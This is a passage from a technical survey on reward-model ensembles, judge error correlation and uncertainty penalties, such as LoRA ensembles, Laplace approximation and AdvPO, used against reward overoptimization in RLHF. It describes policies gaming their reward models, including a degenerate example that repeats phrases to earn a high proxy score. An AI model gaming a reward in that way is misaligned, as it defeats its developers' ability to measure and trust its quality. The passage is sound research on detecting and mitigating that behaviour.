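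### Noise in the gold judge looks like shared error

Measuring shared error requires an estimate of true quality, and mistakes in that estimate can distort the result. If a gold judge scores a response 1 point too low, every reward model appears to overrate that response by an extra point, even if the models' own errors are unrelated.

If the gold judge's errors are independent of the reward models' errors and have variance τ², they add τ² to the measured variance of each model's error and to the covariance between every pair. The measured correlation becomes

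(ρσ² + τ²) / (σ² + τ²).

With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.5 and τ² = 1, the measured correlation is 0.75. Five models then appear equivalent to 1.25 independent ones instead of the true 1.67, and the error variance of their mean appears to be 1.6 instead of 0.6. Their disagreement stays at 0.4 because it is calculated without the gold score.

This affects an earlier test in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, which found that four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The test measured errors against a single held-out reward model, so the true figure could be higher. The opposite bias is also possible, because mistakes that a gold judge shares with the ensemble go undetected, as may have happened with T5-XXL in the study of pretraining seeds.

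Using two gold judges with independent errors can remove the judges' noise from the estimate of the ensemble's error variance. The estimate is the covariance between the ensemble's errors relative to one judge and its errors relative to the other, in which the judges' own errors cancel on average. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one noisy judge and 0.623 with two. Any bias the judges share remains in the estimate.

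Independent judges of open-ended answers are hard to find. The researchers compared two held-out reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, and found that the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Because the two models tended to rank the open-ended answers in opposite orders, an ensemble's estimated error on those prompts depends heavily on which model is used as the judge.

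Human votes can cause the same confusion. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used prompted language models to judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. On 2,351 pairs where three judges from different companies all gave a clear verdict, all three disagreed with the human vote 15.8 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, this would have happened 3.5 percent of the time.

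Each pair had only one vote, so a single voter with unusual taste could make all three judges look wrong. When Han and Kim pooled votes to compare whole systems, the judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23. This suggests that noisy votes accounted for much of the apparent overlap. A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models. Chance partly determines each event's outcome, and an unlikely outcome makes every forecaster look wrong in the same direction.

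### How weakly disagreement tracked error in practice

Gleave and Irving knew the true probability of each label, so their comparison of disagreement with actual error, described in the previous section, did not depend on a noisy gold judge. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for the weakest ensembles of 3 models and reached its maximum of 0.36 with 42 models. Even at that maximum, disagreement accounted for only about 13 percent of the variation in how the errors rank.

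One suggestion is that ensembles of thousands of models might give good enough uncertainty estimates. This is doubtful, because adding members gives a more precise measurement of the errors specific to individual members but no information about the error they all share.

The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a summary a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70 percent of the time. This isn't evidence that disagreement among its members identifies mistakes. A predicted probability near 50 percent may reflect real differences of taste between raters, which more training data cannot remove. An uncertainty penalty needs to detect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

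This result is limited to models with at most 1.3 billion parameters and summaries from an existing dataset. Gleave and Irving did not test whether disagreement tracks error better or worse on responses produced by heavy optimization.

### Correlated errors across model families

Researchers have since measured shared errors in much larger collections of models, mostly on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33 percent of the time on the first and 13 percent on the second.

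Part of this overlap comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

Several studies of prompted judges apply the formula for the number of equivalent independent models, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), to whether each judge is right or wrong. The last column in this table gives 1/ρ, the limit the panel would approach if one kept adding judges with the same correlation.

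| Study and panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Noisy labels are unlikely to explain the first row. The correct label for each item in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. On items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues tested label noise by flipping up to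 10 percent of their labels at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226.

Judges from different model families don't reliably make different errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, found a clearer difference, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its configurations were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

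How many errors two models share may depend more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same family. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a similarity measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracies alone. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Errors in the answer keys could contribute, however, since accurate models would all give the same correct answer to a question with a faulty key and be marked wrong.

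Mixing strong and weak judges produces more varied errors but not necessarily better decisions. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's equivalent size from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

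None of these panels consists of reward models trained on the same preference data, and sharing that data could make errors overlap more. The closest evidence comes from two judges that Hossain and colleagues trained from the same Qwen base with different seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second seed increased the panel's equivalent size by only 0.11. A finetune ensemble is more like this pair than like a panel from seven families.

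### Checks that use outside information

A developer can check for shared errors by scoring the optimized responses with a held-out judge that has a different pretrained base, different training data and preferably a different maker. The developer should keep this judge out of both training and the choice of λ. If the ensemble's score keeps rising with n while the held-out score levels off or falls, the ensemble probably shares an error. The most useful responses to read are those with a high ensemble score, low disagreement among members and a low held-out score, because a disagreement penalty would miss them.

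Models with different origins do not necessarily make independent errors. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' answers as right or wrong and found that every judge was more generous to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the two models scored 41 and 51 percent, respectively.

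Agreement between two judges from different companies is also hard to interpret without human labels. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the human conclusion in 22 of 23 system comparisons, but they made the same mistake in the remaining one, so checking one against the other would not have revealed it. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion in 14 comparisons and was right in only 7. Requiring it to agree with either of the other judges left only 8 of the 23 comparisons with a conclusion.

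A developer should therefore test the held-out judge on a small set of trusted human labels before relying on it. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labeled examples to choose between voting methods. With 100 labels, the 95 percent confidence interval for the accuracy of a judge that is right 80 percent of the time extends about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to identify a judge like Luna, but not to rank two good judges.

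Tasks with verifiable answers don't need a learned judge. Math answers can be checked for an exact match with the known answer, and code can be run against a set of tests. Using a single pool of responses per problem, the developer can measure how often the ensemble's choice is correct as n grows. A falling success rate is direct evidence of overoptimization, regardless of how much the ensemble members disagree.

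This check works only if the generator succeeds often enough. In one test in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model passed none of the test suites in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so the results could not distinguish good reward models from bad ones. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, 37 percent of the model's answers were correct. An ensemble of DeBERTa reward models ranked a correct answer first on 62 percent of the problems that had at least one, and the two held-out reward models did so on 73 and 66 percent. Good results on mathematics are still weak evidence about errors in judging tone, formatting or helpfulness.

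Simple statistics can help measure those qualities. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, used measures of length, lists, copying and numbers. The developer should track these statistics throughout training and compare them with the same statistics for the starting policy and for the preferred responses in the preference data.

If length changes a lot, the next step is to compare responses of similar length. If an apparent improvement disappears within each length group, it probably comes from a length bias. A more direct test is to add a sentence that only repeats part of a response and rescore it with every member. The added sentence has no value, so if all the scores rise, the members share the bias.

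## Cutting the cost with adapters and multiple heads

A full ensemble multiplies the compute and memory a reward model needs by the number of members. Smaller designs give all the members one shared base and train only a small separate part for each. In the few direct comparisons so far, these designs did about as well as full ensembles. It is less clear whether disagreement between their members reveals errors, because members that share a base can make the same mistakes.

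### What a full ensemble costs

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, counted the parameters in three ensemble designs. A reward model has a language model with M parameters and a head, the final linear layer that produces the score, with L parameters. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, has A parameters. An ensemble of k full models has k(M + L) parameters. If the k members share one language model but have separate adapters and heads, the total is M + kL + kA. If only the heads are separate, it is M + kL.

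The table applies these formulas to five reward models of 7 billion parameters each, stored at two bytes per parameter. It assumes the adapters add 1.25 percent to the base, as in a Llama 2 experiment in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

| Design | Parameters | Memory for weights | Passes through the base per response |
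|---|---|---|---|
| Five full models | 35 billion | 70 GB | 5 |
| One base, five adapters | 7.09 billion | 14.2 GB | 5 |
| One base, five heads | 7 billion, plus about 20,000 | 14 GB | 1 |

Adapters save memory but not scoring time. Each adapter changes the base model's internal calculations, so the base model has to process a response once per ensemble member. Separate heads all use the same output from the base model, so they need only one pass.

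Memory is often the tighter limit in PPO, which already has to store the policy, a copy of the starting policy, a value model that predicts future reward, and at least one reward model. Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO with even three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models. Training takes more memory than the table shows, because the usual optimizer also stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight it trains. Adapters avoid most of this extra memory because the base model stays frozen.

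### How a low-rank adapter works

The standard adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where the developer chooses a small rank r. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, which is 0.8 percent of the 16.8 million in W.

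Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so every member of a LoRA ensemble starts with the same internal calculations and can differ only in its head. These calculations diverge only as training changes the adapters. Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and suspected that the members were too similar.

### Forcing the adapters apart

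To make the members differ, Zhai and colleagues stacked the A matrices of all N members into one matrix with Nr rows. This matrix has rank at most r if the members are identical, and rank Nr if all the rows are linearly independent. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they used the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches inputs in different directions). They divided this by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so that training could not increase the result just by making the weights larger.

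For two rank-1 members with d = 2, the ratio is 1 if both A matrices are (1, 0). It rises to √2, the maximum for two rows, if one is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1). Even then, the two adapters give the same output for any input whose coordinates are equal, provided their B matrices match. Different weights therefore do not guarantee different scores or different errors.

The ratio is also high before training because the starting weights are random. For five adapters with r = 16 and d = 4,096, drawing the entries independently from a normal distribution gives a ratio of about 99.8 percent of its maximum. At these sizes, the term can do little more than keep the A matrices from becoming more alike during training, and it does not constrain B.

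In the published formula, the rest of the training loss does not limit how much the members disagree, because the Bradley-Terry loss applies to their average score, not to each member separately. If two members each score the preferred response 1 point higher than the other response, the loss is the same as if their margins were 4 and −2, even though the second member then prefers the wrong response. Zhang and colleagues trained each adapter separately, so every member had to fit the preference data.

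### Subtracting the adapters' disagreement in PPO

Zhai and colleagues argued that the KL penalty can fail on bad answers that the policy rarely gives. The penalty for one response depends on log(π/π_init), which is negative if the response has become less likely than it was at the start of training. The response then gets a small bonus, and if the reward model also overrates it, neither term discourages it. The KL penalty does start to discourage the response once training makes it more likely than it was originally.

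Their remedy keeps the KL penalty and replaces the reward with

μ − β₂(u − ū),

where μ is the mean score, u is the standard deviation of the members' scores, ū is the average u over the responses seen so far, and β₂ sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting ū keeps the penalty centered near zero. It barely affects the ranking of responses, since it shifts all their rewards by nearly the same amount.

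A developer copying the method should run each adapter separately. The published formula for a layer averages the adapters' outputs. Applying it at every layer would merge the adapters into a single model and remove most or all of their disagreement.

The researchers tested the method with five adapters on two tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, the reward model had about 350 million parameters, the policy had 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 6 billion relabeled the preference data. For helpful conversation, the policy and the reward model were both Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, trained on human labels. The gold model for this task had 3 billion parameters, but it was trained on more preference data.

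| Task | Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Fully fine-tuned single model | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| Summaries | LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| Summaries | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Conversation | Fully fine-tuned single model | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Conversation | LoRA ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Conversation | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 72.0% | 0.485 |

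The diversity term made no real difference on summaries and a small one on conversation. The calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is suspiciously high in every row. A model that was right 70 percent of the time but whose confidence was always 50 percent would have an error of only 0.20. Zhai and colleagues rescaled the scores before calculating the error, and one version of their probability formula has a reversed sign, so the absolute values are hard to trust. The table also tests only the average score, so it doesn't show whether disagreement between members identifies mistakes.

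The second test of the diversity term addressed that question more directly. For each LoRA ensemble, the researchers trained one policy on the mean score, without an uncertainty penalty, and tracked disagreement as the policy drifted. In the ordinary ensemble, disagreement rose quickly over the first 50 nats, so it was hard to use disagreement to tell good responses from the over-optimized ones that appeared between roughly 50 and 100 nats. With the diversity term, disagreement rose gradually throughout.

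A gradual rise is more useful for a penalty, but the two ensembles scored responses from different policies, so the difference may partly reflect the responses themselves. Disagreement that only tracks drift adds little to a KL penalty, which already measures drift. To justify the extra computation, disagreement should be higher for the worse responses among those with similar divergence.

The clearest result is that, on summaries, subtracting the diverse LoRA ensemble's disagreement from its mean score removed the decline in gold reward over the tested range. A policy trained on the mean score alone still overoptimized significantly. The penalty also raised the final gold reward and lowered the final proxy reward. These results are averages over four seeds. Because both runs used a diverse LoRA ensemble, the comparison separates the effect of the penalty from that of averaging.

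Zhai and colleagues also reported much higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF on both tasks, with a smaller KL divergence on summaries. But the ordinary runs used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of adapters, averaging, diversity and the penalty. They did not run penalized PPO with an ordinary LoRA ensemble, so the gold-reward results can't show whether the diversity term was necessary. They acknowledged that calculating the nuclear norm takes extra time and that the penalty may be too large for good responses close to the training data.

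### Adapters compared with separate heads

Zhang and colleagues compared full, LoRA and multi-head ensembles, each with three members. The policy and the reward models started from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge how often the resulting answers beat those of a GPT-3 baseline.

Best-of-n sampling used n = 50, 100 and 200, which correspond to KL divergences of 2.9 to 4.3 nats, with ten seeds. All three ensembles beat a single reward model, and the full and LoRA ensembles did best. The PPO experiments used five seeds and did not include the full ensemble, and the LoRA ensemble had the highest win rates. These results support using adapters when memory is short, but the optimization was too light to provide much evidence about the decline that Zhai and colleagues saw at 50 to 100 nats.

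The researchers also scored the final PPO policies on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions. LoRA averaged 4.35, separate heads 4.20 and the full ensemble 4.16, with reported uncertainties of 0.10 to 0.14. If those are standard errors, LoRA's lead over each of the others is only about one standard error of the difference. The full-ensemble result is puzzling because the researchers state in the same paper that PPO with that ensemble was impossible to run.

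LoRA had a different training schedule as well. Adapters alone performed poorly on a base that had never predicted rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole base with several heads on simulated preferences. They then trained the adapters and heads on human preferences. Training last on human data could have improved the scores even if the adapters added no useful diversity. (Zhai and colleagues did not describe such a first stage, yet their adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on accuracy, so the need for it may depend on the setup.)

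Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, with several coefficients. The results did not differ significantly from those of the plain mean for either LoRA or separate heads. They support averaging with these low-compute methods but provide no evidence that the disagreement is useful.

### Several heads on one encoder

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, the 2024 follow-up to Coste and colleagues' work, tested the design that needs the least compute in a longer PPO run. Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford trained one shared encoder with three linear heads and rewarded the policy with the lowest of the three scores. They compared this with a single reward model and with the lowest score from three full reward models. The policy and each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and 25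 percent of the preference labels were wrong.

Gold reward rose and then fell with the single reward model over 15 passes through the PPO data. The three heads largely avoided that decline and ended with gold reward similar to the full ensemble's, averaged over three seeds.

The heads also needed less training. Ahmed and colleagues trained the shared model for one pass through the preference data and each of the three full models for three passes. If every pass takes the same compute, training the shared model would take about a ninth as much as training the full models. The researchers claimed large savings in memory and time but published no measurements of either.

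When Ahmed and colleagues trained the full ensemble for only one pass, it failed to prevent overoptimization. This is odd if diversity explains the benefit, because three separate models can differ more than three heads on one encoder. The researchers suggested that the shared design might better handle features that the data leave underspecified. Differences in training, or chance across three seeds, could also explain the result.

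The encoder turns a response into a list of numbers z, and linear head i scores it as hᵢ · z plus a constant. For a fixed encoder, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, so training pulls all the heads toward the same weights. They stay different mainly in directions where the training comparisons hardly vary, because training barely changes their random starting weights there. Their disagreement can therefore flag a response with unusual features, but not an error in the features themselves. For example, if the encoder represents padding and useful detail with the same numbers, every head gives them the same credit.

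Ahmed and colleagues also trained the encoder, but all three heads still received the same output from it. They did not test the mean of the heads in PPO, so we can't rule out that taking the minimum contributed little. They also did not report centering the scores, so the minimum may often have come from the same head.

Three may not be the best number of heads. Ahmed and colleagues chose three because, they wrote, earlier work had found no gain from four or five. But Coste and colleagues had found four noticeably better than three. Extra heads add almost no computation, so a developer can easily test more.

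### Different scores or different errors

Forcing ensemble members to differ can increase their measured diversity while making their mean less accurate. Suppose five reward models have errors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If independent random noise with variance 0.5 is added to each model's scores, the expected disagreement rises from 0.08 to 0.48, and the correlation between errors falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The ensemble is more diverse by both measures, but the error variance of its mean rises from 0.92 to 1.02, and the extra disagreement contains no information about which responses the models overrate.

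A diversity term therefore works only if the ensemble's average stays accurate and its members disagree more on responses that the ensemble scores wrongly. Showing that the term increases disagreement, or even that it makes errors less correlated, is not enough. None of the 2024 experiments measured whether disagreement was larger on the optimized responses that the ensemble scored wrongly.

In February 2026, *RewardUQ* compared 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen base with eight rank-16 LoRA adapters and two other methods, using fixed responses from the RewardBench benchmark. Each method gave every response a range of plausible rewards, which for the heads was the mean plus or minus two standard deviations. A prediction about which of two responses was better counted as confident if their ranges did not overlap. The main score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalized confident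 wrong ones.

No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. On ordinary Qwen3 models, the heads did worse than LoRA, which could adapt the base model to the task. The heads did much better on Skywork models, which were already reward models trained on about 26 million comparisons. A developer who has a good reward model can therefore add heads to it cheaply, but one starting from a general language model has more reason to pay for adapters. Because of cost, the researchers tested LoRA only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, but tested heads on models of up to 32 billion.

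*RewardUQ* also included a simpler way to maintain diversity, a loss term that keeps each head near its random starting weights. The search for the best settings chose a nonzero strength for this term on eight of ten base models. This is weak evidence that the term helps, because two of the three available strengths were nonzero, so random choices would have picked a nonzero strength for between six and seven models on average.

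Training members on different data is another option. *POETS* (2026) used an ensemble of policies with small adapters in the last layer and gave every training sample a separate random weight for each member. The weights came from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which gives a weight of zero about 37 percent of the time. The policies needed this reweighting to stay diverse, and raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 256 further increased diversity and improved optimization. The policies write responses, though, so the result may not carry over to reward models. Gleave and Irving had trained each of their reward models on a different half of the data and still found only a weak link between disagreement and error.

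Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) also used penalized three-member ensembles as baselines in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*. The main text does not specify whether those baselines used adapters, but the results extend PPO tests of the penalty to larger models. The policy had 7 billion parameters, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model scored its responses. The table gives average gold rewards for a single reward model and for the variance rule.

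| Reward model and test | Single, original labels | Variance rule, original labels | Single, 20% flipped | Variance rule, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, helpful | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 2B, harmless | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 7B, helpful | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 7B, harmless | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The variance rule did better in all four tests with flipped labels, which fits the earlier finding that ensembles help most when labels are noisy. With the original labels, it helped only the larger reward models. The tests had no plain-mean baseline, so much of the gain could come from averaging.

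Sun and colleagues' own method used disagreement within a LoRA ensemble to help choose responses to relabel. They trained a policy on the ensemble's mean score, kept the half of its responses with the most disagreement, and then kept the half of those with the most influence on training. They had GPT-4 rate the selected responses and retrained the adapters on its ratings. The resulting policies earned gold rewards of 0.80 to 0.91, above every baseline in the table. Selecting by influence alone did worse, so disagreement seems to have helped find responses worth relabeling. But the gain also depends on new information from GPT-4, which a penalty calculated from existing reward models does not use.

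A developer can test adapters or heads for useful disagreement without running PPO for each design. The developer would save responses from several stages of one PPO run, score them with every ensemble, and get separate ratings from a trusted judge. The test is whether, among responses from the same stage, each ensemble most overrates those it disagrees on most. Running it with and without a diversity term would show whether the term helps the penalty find errors or only spreads out the scores.

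## Estimating the variance of a single reward model

Some methods estimate the uncertainty of a single reward model's score from how much a response differs from the preference data or from what the policy normally writes. They need less computation than an ensemble of several reward models, and in principle they can flag an unfamiliar response that every ensemble member would overrate. Between 2024 and 2026, four research groups reported that penalties based on these estimates reduce overoptimization in policies of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. None of the groups directly tested whether the penalties catch errors that ensembles miss.

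### The Laplace approximation

Training gives a reward model one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the same comparisons almost as well. Bayesian methods describe all of them with a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior. A response's score is uncertain if plausible weights give the response very different scores.

The exact posterior of a neural network is too complicated to calculate. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centered on the trained weights, in five steps.

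1. Fit the weights θ by maximizing the log posterior L(θ). This is the log-likelihood of the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, minus (κ/2)‖θ‖². The subtracted term comes from assuming, before seeing any data, that each weight is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/κ. Call the best weights θ̂.
2. Calculate the curvature H, the matrix of second derivatives of −L at θ̂. High curvature in some direction means that moving the weights that way quickly worsens the fit.
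3. Treat the posterior as normal. Near θ̂, L(θ) is approximately L(θ̂) − ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂), with no first-order term because the slope is zero at a maximum. Exponentiating this gives a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance matrix Σ = H⁻¹.
4. Linearize the network. For weights near θ̂, the score of a response is approximately its trained score plus gᵀ(θ − θ̂), where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights.
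5. Read off the variance. If θ has the normal distribution from step 3, the linearized score has the trained score as its mean and gᵀΣg as its variance.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied these steps to a reward model trained with LoRA, treating only the adapter weights as uncertain. This keeps the matrices smaller, but Σ would still have 10 billion entries with even 100,000 adapter weights, so practical versions store an approximation. Computing g also requires a backward pass through the network for each response.

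In Yang and colleagues' expression for Σ, the prior term κ reduces the curvature instead of adding to it, so a stronger prior would make the weights more uncertain. The signs in the published formulas are therefore worth checking before implementing the method.

### A two-parameter example

Suppose a reward model scores a response as w₁ × usefulness + w₂ × length, with both features measured relative to a typical response. It is trained on 100 comparisons in which the first response is one unit more useful and one unit longer than the second. Labelers preferred the first response in 80 of them. The data can't separate the effects of the two features, so with κ = 1 both weights are 0.67.

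For a linear model like this one, the curvature is

H = κI + sum over comparisons of p(1 − p)ddᵀ,

where d is the difference in features between the two responses and p is the predicted chance that labelers prefer the first. Here d is always (1, 1) and p is 0.79. H has 17.4 on its diagonal and 16.4 elsewhere, so its inverse, Σ, has 0.515 on its diagonal and −0.485 elsewhere. The negative entries mean that if one weight is higher than estimated, the other is probably lower, because the data mostly determine their sum.

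The gradient of a linear score is just the list of features, which makes gᵀΣg easy to calculate for two new responses.

| Response | Features (usefulness, length) | Score | Variance | Score − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, more useful and longer | (1, 1) | 1.3 | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| B, padded | (0, 3) | 2.0 | 4.6 | −0.3 |

B wins on score alone. Its variance is high because no training comparison tested length separately from usefulness, and the penalty puts A ahead.

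An ensemble would not help here, because this training objective has a single best solution. Five reward models trained to convergence with different seeds would reach the same weights and give B the same score of 2.0, so the ensemble's variance would be zero. The Laplace variance depends on what the data leave undetermined, not on differences between training runs.

Penalizing variance does not protect against consistently biased labels. Suppose the dataset also had 400 comparisons between equally useful responses that differed in length by one unit, and labelers chose the longer one 70 percent of the time. The model would accurately learn the labelers' preference for length, which would raise B's score to 2.5 and lower its variance to 0.10, so a penalty with λ = 0.5 would subtract only 0.05.

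### Laplace penalties in best-of-n sampling

Yang and colleagues, who included Coste, tested the method in Coste and colleagues' setup, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter Pythia model with rank-8 adapters. Its base model appears to be the one behind Coste and colleagues' 44-million-parameter proxies, since the 70-million-parameter model has about 44 million parameters without the layer that predicts words.

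The policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers ranked the responses by the trained score alone, by the score minus λ standard deviations, or by the score minus λ times the variance, with λ equal to 1, 3, 5 or 10.

Gold reward began to fall at very large n with the trained score alone. Both penalties improved gold reward, especially at high KL divergence. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at lower divergence. Yang and colleagues call the benefits considerable but show them only in plots, with no number for the gain.

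This comparison isolates the penalty better than most ensemble experiments. The Laplace approximation leaves the trained score unchanged, so any difference between the penalized and unpenalized rankings must come from the penalty, not from averaging.

The choice of λ mattered more for the standard-deviation penalty than for the variance penalty. When the researchers raised λ as high as 30, performance dropped more with the standard-deviation penalty. One likely reason is that squaring a standard deviation below 1 makes it smaller. At λ = 30, a response with a standard deviation of 0.1 loses 3 points under the standard-deviation penalty but only 0.3 under the variance penalty, so the variance penalty interferes less with the ranking of familiar responses.

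The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which comparisons can't determine, could be another reason to penalize variance rather than standard deviation. In the two-parameter example, adding a constant with a prior variance of 1 would raise both responses' variances by 1. The difference between their variance penalties would stay the same, but the gap between their standard deviations would shrink from 1.9 to 1.3.

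Combining Laplace estimates with an ensemble improved results further. If each member's score has a normal distribution, the variance of the combined distribution is the average of the members' Laplace variances plus the variance of their scores. A response can therefore receive a penalty even when every member gives it the same score.

These results cover only best-of-n sampling. The paper's conclusion states, without figures, that the Laplace penalty earned the highest gold reward in RLHF without a KL penalty. In an example from the appendix, an extremely overoptimized language model was asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, and it repeated phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure transparency" for most of its answer. The response received a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9.

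This paper's divergences also need checking before anyone compares its curves with those from other papers. Its formula for best-of-n adds (n − 1)/n to log n instead of subtracting it. Used as published, it would give 10.4 nats for n = 12,500 instead of 8.4.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

A cheaper estimate considers only the final layer of the reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used this approach in a method called AdvPO. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who compared adapters with separate heads.)

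Let e be the list of numbers that the final layer multiplies by its own weights to get the score. Zhang and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of that score as

U(x, y) = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = κI + sum of eᵢeᵢᵀ.

The sum includes every preferred and rejected response in the training data, and b sets how conservative the estimate is. U is low for a response if the training data contains many responses with similar features, and high if the response combines features in a new way.

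The formula closely resembles the Laplace variance, because e is the gradient of the score with respect to the final layer's weights. But M adds up the features of individual responses, whereas the curvature H depends on differences between the two responses in each comparison. Suppose half the prompts had two long responses and the other half had two short ones. Length would count as well covered in M, although no comparison would show whether people prefer longer answers.

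Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the true reward lies within U plus a constant of the trained score with high probability. The proof doesn't give a usable value for b, so they chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15, looking for the value that stabilized uncertainty late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts.

The main advantage of this method is speed. The reward model already computes e when it scores a response, and M⁻¹ only has to be calculated once. With 4,096 features, each estimate takes about 17 million multiplications, which is negligible compared with running a 7-billion-parameter model.

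### Penalizing each response or the whole policy

One can subtract U from each response's reward, as with an ensemble penalty. AdvPO instead imagines an adversary who chooses one set of final-layer weights for all responses. The adversary wants to make the policy's average reward as low as possible but must stay within the range that the data allow. With z as the average of e over the policy's responses, the two approaches give these objectives:

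Each response: average reward − b × average of √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

Whole policy: average reward − b√(zᵀM⁻¹z)

The whole-policy penalty is never larger than the average penalty, because the length of an average vector is at most the average of the vectors' lengths. For example, suppose the features are again usefulness and length, b = 1, and M⁻¹ is diagonal, with entries 0.01 for usefulness and 1 for length. Half of the policy's responses have features (1, 2) and the other half have (1, −2). Each response has an uncertainty of 2.0, so the average penalty is 2.0. The average of the features is (1, 0), so the whole-policy penalty is 0.1.

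The whole-policy penalty is so small because an error in the length weight would overrate the long responses and underrate the short ones by the same amount. If every response were (1, 2), the errors would not cancel and both penalties would be 2.0. AdvPO therefore penalizes a policy when its responses shift together in a direction that the data left uncertain, such as when they all get longer. However, averaging can hide serious errors on individual prompts if the policy exploits the reward model in opposite directions.

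AdvPO also compares the policy with reference responses, such as answers that people preferred. In that version, z is the policy's average features minus the references' average features. The adversary can then lower the reward only where the policy's responses differ from the references, so AdvPO is less likely to penalize good answers.

### AdvPO's results

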